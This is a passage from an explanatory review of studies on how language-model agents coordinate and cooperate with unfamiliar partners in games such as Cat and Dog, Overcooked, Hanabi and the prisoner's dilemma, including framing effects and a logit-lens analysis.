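Changing the wording also changed the models' behaviour. When the experimenters replaced "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light, the GPT models removed the wall more often. Two small open-weight models that had found the safe strategy under the original wording, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall less often. Qwen3-14B also more often ended the game for 1 point, and translating the whole game into German strengthened that tendency.

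Code agents often assigned signals to animals in alphabetical order. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" comes before "Katze" in German, so two agents that follow the same rule with names in different languages can end up with opposite codes. Names can also help strangers coordinate. In a small card game with two equally good codes and a safe option worth 8 points, code agents from different models mostly used alphabetical order and averaged 9.53 together. Older methods that can't use names choose the safe option. In a closely related game, the only code that earned the full 10 points went against alphabetical order, and the average was 6.48.

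More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average in Cat and Dog fell from 3.23 with low reasoning effort to 0.86 with high effort, because it more often concluded that a shared code existed when it reasoned for longer. Claude Opus 5 improved, from never removing the wall at low effort to removing it 74% of the time at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it at most 11% of the time at any setting, far less than the older GPT-5.2.

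The most reliable remedy for Cat and Dog was a short text of shared principles in every agent's prompt. It instructed agents to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary convention, which they could identify by asking whether another convention would have worked just as well. With this text, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored exactly 5 in every pairing. Without it, average scores for the pairings ranged from −1 to 7, though each average comes from only five games. Worked examples of good coordination in other games helped much less.

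In other games, the principles sometimes made agents too cautious. The ten-round game allows time to establish a code, but with the principles in its prompt, Grok 4.1 Fast paid to reveal the answer in every round, and its average fell from 95.8 to 50. On the bridge, its average rose because the heavily penalized collapses stopped, but its failure rate rose from 14% to 30% as the two players waited for each other to go first. Code agents' average with other models' programs rose from −0.51 to 4.46 in Cat and Dog, but they improved little in most other games.

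The remedy assumes that developers agree on the text beforehand, which makes their agents a little less like strangers. In Cat and Dog, it is nearly enough for one side to adopt the remedy, because once Alice removes the wall, Bob only has to name the animal in front of him.

### Agents that test and revise their own programs

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 30 November 2026) reported far better results. Chirra and Jakob Foerster worked on both studies. In the newer study, a language model had up to two hours in a workspace where it could write and run programs. It was told to maximise the score with independently made partners, but it could test its programs only in self-play. The model wrote a program, ran it, logged the result and revised the program. Six separate runs, with differently worded instructions, produced six programs, which then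 played together without further calls to the model.

The experiments used two games on which older methods had large cross-play gaps. In Overcooked V2, two cooks prepare dishes together, but only one can see the recipe. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. In the "demo" layouts, the informed cook can start the dish so that the other sees the first ingredient. The "grounded" layouts have a button that displays the recipe but deducts 5 points. The "test-time" layouts have only arbitrary signals, so the cooks must work out a code as they play. In Yokai, players look at face-down cards and try to move them into groups of the same colour.

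Each cell below gives the self-play score, then the cross-play score between runs of the same method. The Yokai column is for nine cards and perfect memory.

| Method | Demo, wide | Grounded, simple | Test-time, simple | Yokai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play training | 195 / 40 | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 7.5 / 1.6 |
| Other-play | 162 / 62 | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 6.6 / 4.8 |
| Population training | 45 / 13 | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | not reported |
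| GPT-6 Astra, coding | 213 / 211 | 138 / 137 | 161 / 155 | 7.5 / 7.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding | 212 / 203 | 134 / 134 | 174 / 172 | 7.0 / 7.0 |

The gaps nearly disappear for the coding agents. In the grounded layout, they score lower in self-play than agents trained by self-play, probably because using the button lowers their score, while the others use a private code that carries no penalty. The population-trained agents do badly even when paired with themselves, so their results reflect the difficulty of training them on this game more than the value of varied partners.

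The test-time column is the most surprising, because Hayler and colleagues' principles made agents give up on forming codes. One of GPT-6 Astra's programs places a marker, records which ingredient the partner adds to the pot, and reuses the markers that led to the right dish. If the marker changes after cooking begins, the partner's half of the program treats the change as a correction. A program by Claude Fable 5.1 keeps 17 hypotheses about what its partner's position and direction might mean, including that they mean nothing, and updates their probabilities after each delivery. These programs adapt to the partner within a game, using rules the models wrote in advance.

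Programs written by different models also worked together. In every Overcooked V2 layout and Yokai setting that Chirra and colleagues tested, these mixed pairs scored higher than the best older method did in cross-play. The researchers also designed two new kitchen layouts to check that the models weren't recalling known solutions. On the first, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 74 in self-play and 66 in cross-play, while an ordinary self-play method scored 90 and 31. On the second, Astra's programs scored 81 and 77, while the self-play method scored 80 and 36.

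### Why the two studies are compatible

The studies used different games and mostly different models, so both sets of results can be right. Much of the improvement comes from the newer models. In the sixteen-card version of Yokai, GPT-6 Astra scored 8.03 in cross-play, while GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model in the same coding set-up, scored 0.05.

Revision also helped. Chirra and colleagues had three models write a program in one go, as in the earlier study, and the revised programs had higher cross-play scores than these unrevised ones in 25 of 30 comparisons. Revision could turn a useless program from Luna into a decent one. In the wide demo layout, for example, Luna's score rose from 7 to 110. Astra's score there rose only from 186 to 211, and its first drafts already beat the best older training method in nine of the ten settings.

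Writing policies as programs can't be the whole explanation, because Hayler and colleagues' code agents did so too and seemed more prone to arbitrary codes than the text agents. The advantage of a program is that the model can run it through many games, find where it fails and change it.

Both studies tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which allows a closer comparison. As a text agent in Cat and Dog, it almost always gambled on a signal instead of giving up 5 points to remove the wall. In the simple grounded kitchen, where using the recipe button also takes away 5 points, the programs it wrote without revision scored 130 in both cross-play and self-play. Neither a newer model nor revision can explain the difference. It probably arises partly because 5 points is little in the kitchen, where each correct dish earns 20 and the cooks deliver many. Planning a whole policy instead of a single move may also matter.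 The later study did not include Cat and Dog, so it is unknown whether agents that revise their programs would remove the wall.

### Do runs of one method stand in for strangers?

In 2020, Hu and colleagues called cross-play a "cheap proxy" for playing with people, reasoning that agents that can't work with agents from other runs of their own training method are unlikely to work with anyone else. A low cross-play score therefore suggests that an agent will do badly with unfamiliar partners. A high score is weaker evidence that it will do well, because runs of one method have a lot in common, so Chirra and colleagues treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient.

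In Cat and Dog, code agents written by Gemini 3 Pro averaged 10.00 when paired with other Gemini programs and −1.63 when paired with programs by other models. For GPT-5.2, the averages were 9.54 and −3.03. A developer who tested either model's programs only with each other would have seen the high scores and missed the poor results with unfamiliar partners.

Agents trained with older methods also scored worse with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi. In the 2021 experiments, other-play agents averaged 21.77 points with agents from other training runs but 8.55 with a bot that imitates human play. Agents from different runs played well together largely because they had all come to rely on hints about numbers. They averaged 4.05 with a bot trained to prefer hints about colours.

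Chirra and colleagues added two kinds of Hanabi partner that none of the competing methods had produced. The AH2AC2 bots learned from records of human games. Hobbyists wrote the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows the H-group conventions, a published system that many keen players learn. In one condition, the coding agents received the first level of that system as text.

| Method | Self-play | Own other runs | AH2AC2 bots | Will-Hanabi bot |
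|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-entropy training | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid, given the conventions | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

High-entropy training, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied while it learns, scores best when agents from separate training runs play together and worst with both kinds of bot. Off-belief learning does well with one kind and badly with the other, so a good result with one unfamiliar partner may not carry over to another. Giving Claude Fable 5.1 the conventions added more than 5 points with the bot that follows them and none with the bots that learned from human games. The hybrid is a neural network that learns by self-play while an extra training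 term pulls it towards the moves of a program written by GPT-6 Astra. It scored higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than that bot scores with itself (21.05).

The bots' play is partly familiar to a language model. The four models that the team questioned about the H-group conventions earned 83% to 89% of the available points without the text. Some of Claude Fable 5.1's lead over off-belief learning in the last column may therefore come from training on the hobbyists' rules, which an agent trained from scratch never saw. Language models also learn from overlapping text, so programs written by two companies' models may work well together partly because the models share habits. People who meet for the first time also share habits, and shared habits may help an agent work with people too, but only if the agent's habits match theirs.

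There is less evidence from games with people. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who averaged 15.75 points with an other-play bot and 9.15 with a self-play bot. The other-play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on 3. The self-play bot had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random seed of their training, so its cross-play score gave little indication that it would do poorly with people.

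A score can also fail to show what a partner doesn't understand. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) measured the use of conventions in Hanabi directly. For every card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They then subtracted the actual failure rate. For example, if plays with a 40% calculated risk fail only 10% of the time, something beyond the literal hints accounts for the difference of 30 percentage points. The difference was 26.2 points for people on a Hanabi website, 1.6 for first-level off-belief agents and 21.7 for fifth-level ones.

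People and the more advanced agents shared most conventions. They differed most when a hint about one card tells the player to play another. For such colour hints, people gained 61 points over the literal prediction, while the fifth-level agents gained 14. These plays are rare, under 3% of the total for people, and the fifth-level agents still had a higher average score than people, 24.16 against 18.52. An evaluator could not tell from the agents' scores, or from cross-play among them, that they had missed this way of hinting.

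Written conventions can teach part of it. In a move called the finesse, one player hints a card that can't be played yet, and the next player infers that they hold the missing card and plays it. In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's programs completed none of the available finesses without the H-group text and 32% with it, compared with 48% for the Will-Hanabi bot. But the website's players belong to a community that teaches these conventions. Somebody who learned Hanabi at home may never have heard of a finesse, and an agent that tries one with such a partner is, like Alice, sending a signal that the other player may not understand.

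## Unfamiliar partners whose interests conflict with the agent's

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A stranger may therefore profit by cheating the agent, whereas a stranger in Cat and Dog may misread the agent's signals but has no reason to cheat it. The agent in a mixed-motive game has to find out what kind of partner it faces and respond accordingly.

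The repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 90% chance of another round shows the value of finding out whether a new partner reciprocates. Suppose the partner plays tit for tat with probability q and otherwise always defects. By the totals given earlier, an agent that plays tit for tat expects 30q + 9(1 − q) points, and one that always defects expects 14q + 10(1 − q). Tit for tat is better whenever q is above 1/17, or about 6%. Compared with constant defection, it loses 1 point against a defector and gains 16 against a partner that reciprocates, so cooperating in the first round is a low-risk test, provided the agent then acts on the result.

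An agent that did well in its tests can do worse after any of four changes. Its partner may use a strategy the agent hasn't encountered, or run on another company's model. The agent may face a new stranger every round, who has no personal reason to repay what the agent did to the previous one. Or the partner may stay the same while the agent's record of past rounds gets longer, so the agent still sees old defections.

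### A new strategy

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models in an iterated prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 strategies, including those from Axelrod's original competition. The matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The models did about as well as the best classical strategies, and sometimes better. Part of the evidence is a count of wins, which is an odd measure for this game because tit for tat, which won Axelrod's tournaments, can never outscore its partner in a match.

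In a second experiment, the partner changed strategy partway through the match. The results table shows that the best model took 3.7 rounds to recover and ten human participants took 5.4, but the paper's introduction states that the models adapted more slowly than people. The table also lists an average payoff of 4.25 points a round for the model against a partner that never switched, but the model cooperated 81.4% of the time, so under the stated rewards it could average at most 3.37. "Recovery" is also a doubtful goal, because when a cooperative partner began defecting, the models' cooperation fell by about 20% and then gradually rose again, which is a mistake if the partner keeps defecting. The experiment shows that the models reacted to a switch, but it is weak evidence that they react faster or better than people.

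Extortion is harder to spot than constant defection. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies that cooperate just often enough to make giving in worthwhile. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one such partner cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after it alone cooperated, 7/26 after it alone defected, and never after both defected. If the agent always cooperates, this partner cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds in the long run. The agent then averages 1.91 points per round and the partner 3.73. Compared with the 1 point each would get from mutual defection, the partner gains three times as much as the agent. With a generous strategy, the player using it bears more of the loss when cooperation falls short.

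Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, paired five open models with two extortionate and two generous partners, in 50 matches of 30 rounds for each. They used two measures:

- Discrimination is the cooperation rate with generous partners minus the rate with extortionate ones.
- The drop after betrayal is the cooperation rate after both players cooperated minus the rate after the agent cooperated and its partner defected.

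An agent that ignores its partner scores about 0 on both measures. Among the three models trained to reason at length before answering, discrimination was +0.53 for Qwen3-8B, +0.33 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and +0.02 for Olmo-3-7B-Think. The two ordinary instruction-following models averaged −0.03. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, had a drop of −0.28, meaning it cooperated more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation.

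In its written reasoning, Qwen3-8B calculated that if the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 4p + 1, so defecting is always better. This is right for a single round, but it ignores how the partner will respond in the next one. Jung and colleagues then added a one-sentence reminder to the prompt that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total. Qwen3-8B's discrimination rose from +0.53 to +0.80, mainly because it kept cooperating with generous partners. Llama showed no such improvement.

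High discrimination doesn't always mean a high score. Against the extortionate partner described above, an agent that refuses to cooperate earns 1 point a round instead of 1.91. The reasoning models ended up near mutual defection with the extortioners. Refusing helps the agent if the extortioner can learn from it, as a person might, but the partners in this test were fixed programs.

### Another provider's model

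*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models behaved fairly similarly in competition and coordination, but in the ten games about cooperation, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The two ends of that range come from different tests. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other and scripted strategies, while nine frontier models played only scripted strategies, with one trial per combination. A model that reciprocates will cooperate less among defectors, so some of the differences may reflect the partners. But the partners can't explain the extremes, because after a partner cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%.

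Cooperation rates also changed between versions from the same company. Among Google's models, the rate rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the fall may reflect the newest small models more than the company's training as a whole. Still, a firm that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would have given everyone who dealt with its agent a much less cooperative partner.

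A model's average cooperation rate doesn't show when it cooperates or how it responds to defection. Players in the main cooperation games knew that every match lasted ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds but never in the last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round, when nobody could punish a defection. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time at that point. When a partner had just defected, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 4.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 0.3%.

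Suppose an agent uses tit for tat against idealised versions of these partners for ten rounds. It again gets 9 points with a partner who always defects and 30 with one who always cooperates. With a partner who defects only in the last round, the agent gets 27 and the partner gets 32. If the agent had been tested only with copies of itself, it would always have scored 30. If it also makes occasional mistakes, a partner who almost never forgives is much more dangerous than a forgiving one, because a single mistake can end cooperation for the rest of the match.

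These figures are a guide to what might happen between frontier models from different companies, because Affonso's frontier models never played each other.

### A new stranger every round

If partners change every round and know nothing about each other's past, each round is close to a one-shot game, and defecting is the better choice for each player. People cooperate less under these conditions. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) uses data from a 2022 experiment in which people played 100 rounds. Those with a fixed partner cooperated 56.1% of the time, and those with changing partners cooperated 28.5% of the time.

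Gao and Raffo tested five small open models with the same payoffs, and most did not follow the human pattern. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions, and Falcon 7B's cooperation rate stayed above 87% in both. Gemma 7B's rate fell only from 93% to 88%. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more with changing partners, as did Microsoft's Phi Mini, whose rate rose from 28% to 50%.

Each figure appears to come from a single run of 100 rounds, so the smaller differences may be noise. The "changing partners" were also artificial, because the prompt said the opponent would change and the model played against an agent without memory. Qwen cooperated unconditionally and earned 300 points in both versions, above the human averages of 212 and 157, because its partner also cooperated every time, but it would have earned nothing against a constant defector.

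Larger models did respond to changing partners in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They instructed each model to maximise its own points. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and a trust game. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and slightly undercutting the other earns a bonus. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

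Tewolde and colleagues combined each game with arrangements meant to support cooperation:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with 80% probability and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** partners change every round, but each player sees the new partner's recent record. A fuller version adds the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players can let a third party choose for them, according to a plan that everyone knows.
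- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

In the table below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The scores are averages over all the models, including mixed pairings.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
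| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

In theory, full cooperation can be an equilibrium among selfish players under all of these arrangements. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the differences depend on what the models expect and how well they reason.

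When partners change, an agent's actions are less closely tied to their consequences. In this study's repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting on a cooperator gains 1 point immediately but can lose an expected 4 later, because the same partner can defect in return. With changing partners, the defector faces that loss only if strangers read its record, interpret it correctly and act on it. Interpretation matters because a past defection may have been a betrayal or a fair response to somebody else's betrayal. One solution is to treat players as "bad" only if they defected on "good" partners. This requires the fuller record, but the models did worse when they had it.

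The models gave strangers little reason to cooperate. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record, and they defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected. In the games with reputation, 58% of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other player. With the simpler record, the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 1.32 to 1.54 when the chance of another round fell from 90% to 70%, even though a good reputation is less valuable when fewer rounds are likely to follow.

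A simpler signal may be easier to use. In single-round games with strangers, Jung and colleagues gave each partner a public score from −5 to +5 and a short history that matched it. Reasoning models' cooperation rate was 53 percentage points higher with high-scoring partners than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-following models' was 37 points higher. The reasoning models also cooperated 12 points more when told that future opponents would see their choice. When the choice was private, they sometimes defected more against a partner with a score of +5 than against one with +4, perhaps because they saw a chance to exploit a very trusting stranger. These models were much smaller than those in CoopEval, so the results don't show that a score would have helped the CoopEval models.

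### Why contracts hold up better

A contract can remove an agent's need to predict whether its partner will cooperate. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a contract entitles each player who cooperates to 2 points from the other. If both cooperate, the transfers cancel and each keeps 2. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2 and the defector gets 3 − 2 = 1. Cooperating therefore gives the agent 2 points and defecting gives it 1, whatever the partner does. The partner must still accept the contract, and somebody has to enforce it.

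Each model proposed a contract, and the players then voted on the proposals. One good proposal was often enough, because the other players could recognise and accept it. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection for a player, whatever the other players chose. The trust game was harder, and in it the models scored higher with repetition than with contracts.

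Mediation offers similar protection. A good mediator cooperates on everyone's behalf if all players delegate to it, and otherwise defects for those who did, so a player who delegates in the prisoner's dilemma can't end up as the only cooperator. Even so, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, which lowered the scores of mixed groups.

Average scores under contracts can hide how badly some models do. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point that every player gets when all defect, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.64. Claude's figure has a wide margin of error, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe the model as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. The comparison with changing partners is also indirect, because they tested contracts in single games among a mix of models, without rematching.

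Cooperation also depends on which partners are around. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that score best. This changed how often the models met each other, but not the models themselves. The average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99 under repetition and to about 1 under mediation and contracts. Without any of these arrangements, the average score fell to 0.02.

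### A longer history

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that language model agents often cooperated less when they could see more past rounds, even though more information about a partner should make it easier to tell an exploiter from a cooperator who made a mistake. They ran seven open models in four types of game for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. The agents could see between 0 and 80 past rounds. Cooperation declined as the visible history grew longer in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

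With no history, most models defected most of the time. Seeing two rounds was often enough to make them cooperate, but they cooperated less as the history grew longer. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of prisoner's dilemma decisions when it saw two rounds and in 20.6% when it saw 80. In the trust game, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate fell from 51.2% to 9.5%, and its average reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19. But Llama-3.3-70B almost always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma at every history length above zero.

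To separate the effect of the record's length from that of its contents, Liu and colleagues showed the models 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested this way, so the defections in the record, rather than its length, reduce cooperation. This doesn't prove that the models were unreasonable, since any agent that reciprocates should cooperate more with a partner whose record shows no defections. Stronger evidence that they were comes from trust games in which the two players had unequal memories. Llama-4-Scout, seeing two rounds, cooperated 28 percentage points more than its partner, which saw 80 rounds of the same match.

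Asking models to reason in writing often reduced cooperation. With 80 rounds in view, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% with it, in the game where the effect was largest for that model. The type of reasoning mattered too. Training Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in the public goods game raised its cooperation in the trust game from 34.8% to 100%, also with 80 rounds in view.

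All of these partners were copies of the same model, so forgiving them was usually good for both players. Forgiving a partner that constantly exploits the agent would hurt the agent. The newly trained Mistral's near-perfect cooperation could reflect better judgement about the future or a habit of always cooperating, and both would look the same in games between copies.

### Why the studies disagree about adaptability

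The studies use "adapting" for different things, and test it on different models.

| Study | Models | What counts as adapting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Not named | Recovering quickly after the partner switches | 3.7 rounds |
| Jung and colleagues | Five open models, 7 to 12 billion parameters | Cooperating more with generous than with extortionate partners | From about 0 to +0.53 |
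| Gao and Raffo | Five small open models | Cooperating less with changing partners, as people do | Little change, or the opposite change |
| Affonso | 25 models, including frontier models | Cooperating more after cooperation than after defection | From −8 to +88 percentage points |

The results differ partly because the studies tested different models. Llama 3.1 8B adapts poorly in both of these studies that tested it, whereas the frontier Claude models in Affonso's study respond strongly to what their partner just did. Behavior that counts as good adaptation in one study can also count as a fault in another. An agent that stops cooperating after a defection does well on Jung and colleagues' measures, but in Liu and colleagues' games the same behavior can lead two copies of the agent to keep punishing each other.

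Instructions also affect how much an agent cooperates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the models that almost always defected in CoopEval's one-shot games, where its instructions were to maximise its own points. In Affonso's study, the same model was in a group of Claude models that cooperated about 70% of the time. Those games were repeated, and the prompts appear to have listed the rules and payoffs without setting a goal.

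The contrast was even sharper for Llama-3.3-70B, which cooperated nearly always in Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. In Affonso's games, it cooperated 14.3% of the time after its partner cooperated and 22.2% after its partner defected. Liu and colleagues told it to aim for long-term rewards and paired it with a copy of itself in a game that would probably continue. Affonso announced a fixed number of rounds, used many different partners, and pooled the results of ten games. In one of the ten, players choose whether to go to a bar that may be crowded, so doing the opposite of the others is often sensible. Because the studies differ in all these ways, their results don't show which difference changed the model's behaviour.

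## The same game in different words

Affonso's study and that of Liu and colleagues differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of wording. To isolate it, an experimenter has to make a payoff-preserving change, which alters the story, names or action labels but not the payoffs.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes two prompts that describe the same game in different words. In one, the game is called a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the actions are "cooperate" and "defect". In the other, the game is never named, and the choice is between cooperating fairly with another person and exploiting them for personal gain. Both prompts include the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an instruction to maximise points over ten rounds. According to *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026),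 moralised wording led to more cooperation than the standard wording, and it also raised the average payoff when two language models played each other.

### A score for robustness to wording

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues measure how much a model's behaviour depends on the framing, meaning the story, names and labels. Let p(a) and q(a) be the shares of decisions in which the model picks action a under two framings, and let m(a) be the midpoint between them. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart the two sets of shares are:

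D = ½ Σ p(a) log₂[p(a)/m(a)] + ½ Σ q(a) log₂[q(a)/m(a)]

The robustness score is R = 1 − D. It is 1 if the model behaves identically under both framings, and 0 if it always picks one action under the first and the other action under the second. With more than two framings, the score uses the pair with the largest D, so adding framings can lower the score but never raise it.

Suppose a model cooperates 20% of the time in one story and 80% in another. The midpoint is 50%, and the first sum is 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) = −0.264 + 0.542 = 0.278. The second sum is the same by symmetry, so D is 0.278 and R is 0.722. If the rates are 40% and 60%, R is 0.97. Moderate shifts therefore lower R only slightly, so a reader also needs the change in cooperation.

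The data come from *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023), in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 played four games in several settings. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues compared two of the settings, a business meeting between chief executives and a conversation between friends. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated in the business setting and cooperated 98.7% of the time in the friends setting, which gives a score of about 0.05. LLaMa-2's cooperation rate rose from 3.3% to 91.3%. GPT-3.5's rate nearly quadrupled, from 8.7% to 32.3%, but its score is still about 0.94.

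Across all models and games, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report a robustness of 0.783, and cooperation 30.7 percentage points higher among friends. They ran no new trials, but read the cooperation rates off published charts and then shrank every effect by 30% to check that their conclusion would still hold. Without the shrinkage, the rise is about 44 points and the robustness about 0.69. The reported margins of error are about one point either way, but they cover only random variation in the models' answers, not mistakes in reading the charts. The models are also from 2023.

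### From "Cooperate" to "Circle"

Changing a whole story changes many words at once. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) instead removed the recognisable features of the prisoner's dilemma step by step. They tested four open models from 2024, each playing 50 rounds against a copy of itself. The prompt told each model to maximise its own total payoff and answer with one word.

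The first version named the game and stated that mutual defection was the Nash equilibrium. The second left out that statement. The third also dropped the game's name and called it a two-player decision task. The fourth doubled every payoff and added 1, so 5, 3, 1 and 0 became 11, 7, 3 and 1. This doesn't change the incentives. The last replaced the labels Cooperate and Defect with Circle and Square. The table gives the first player's cooperation rate.

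| Version | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No mention of the equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| No name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models almost always cooperated as long as the action was labeled Cooperate. Changing the game's name, changing the size of the payoffs, or telling them that the equilibrium was to defect made little difference. When the labels were shapes instead, the models cooperated only 36% to 52% of the time, about what random choice would produce.

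Llama-3-8B, by contrast, almost always defected in the named game and cooperated much more when the name was removed, although its cooperation rate in the third version varied widely between runs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that it defected because it recognised the prisoner's dilemma, not because it reasoned from the payoffs. Testing it only on the named game would have made it look like a good strategist.

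The larger models' constant cooperation also depended on their answering immediately. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let the models reason step by step first, Llama-3-70B defected in almost every round, and the two Qwen models cooperated far less, though this varied widely between runs. Current frontier models usually reason before they act, so the results for one-word answers may be a poor guide to their behavior.

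### Forty-eight random games

A model might treat Circle and Square oddly in this one game, so Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 two-player games with random payoffs and the same neutral labels. Only six are social dilemmas. In one of them, the players get 5 and 6 points if both choose Square and 6 and 7 if both choose Circle, but each player does better with Square whatever the other does.

In these six dilemmas, the three models that had always cooperated in the named game cooperated in 0 to 39% of rounds. Qwen2.5-72B never exceeded 1%, while Llama-3-70B ranged from 7% to 39%. Llama-3-8B, which had defected in the named game, cooperated 95% of the time in the dilemma just described and 2% or less in four others.

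The listed rates seem to leave out some of the cooperation. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also report how far each pair was from equilibrium. In a dilemma, this distance runs from 0, when both players always defect, to 2, when both always cooperate. In one game, Qwen2.5-32B has a listed rate of 8% but a distance of 0.62, which is possible only if at least one player cooperated in at least 31% of rounds. Even so, no pair of larger models came near the constant cooperation of the named game.

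The payoffs changed here along with the words, so weaker reasons to cooperate may explain part of the drop from the Circle and Square version. In the example, mutual cooperation adds 1 point for each player, compared with 2 in the original game. Removing the familiar words also did not reveal hidden skill at the games. Across all 48 games, play came close to an equilibrium in 42% for Qwen2.5-72B, 17% for Qwen2.5-32B, 8% for Llama-3-8B and none for Llama-3-70B.

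### What happens inside the models

A language model computes its answer in a series of layers, each modifying the result of the one before. With a technique called the logit lens, researchers can convert the intermediate result after any layer into probabilities for the next word, as if that layer were the last.

When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos applied the lens to the named game, the first 24 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers favoured Defect. The probability of Cooperate then surged to 0.95 near the end, and the last layer lowered it to 0.39. In Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, it also surged late, to 0.97, but finished higher than in Llama-3-8B, at 0.82 and 0.59 respectively.

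In Llama-3-8B, the surge appeared in all four versions of the game that used the words Cooperate and Defect. With Circle and Square, the probability of the cooperative action peaked early and then declined to 0.15. Six of the random games also had no surge, and the shape of their curves depended on which label came first in the prompt. The surge was also present in Llama-3-8B before it was trained to follow instructions, and the last layer did not reduce it there. This suggests that the surge probably comes from the pretraining text, although this comparison used an older and less controlled procedure.

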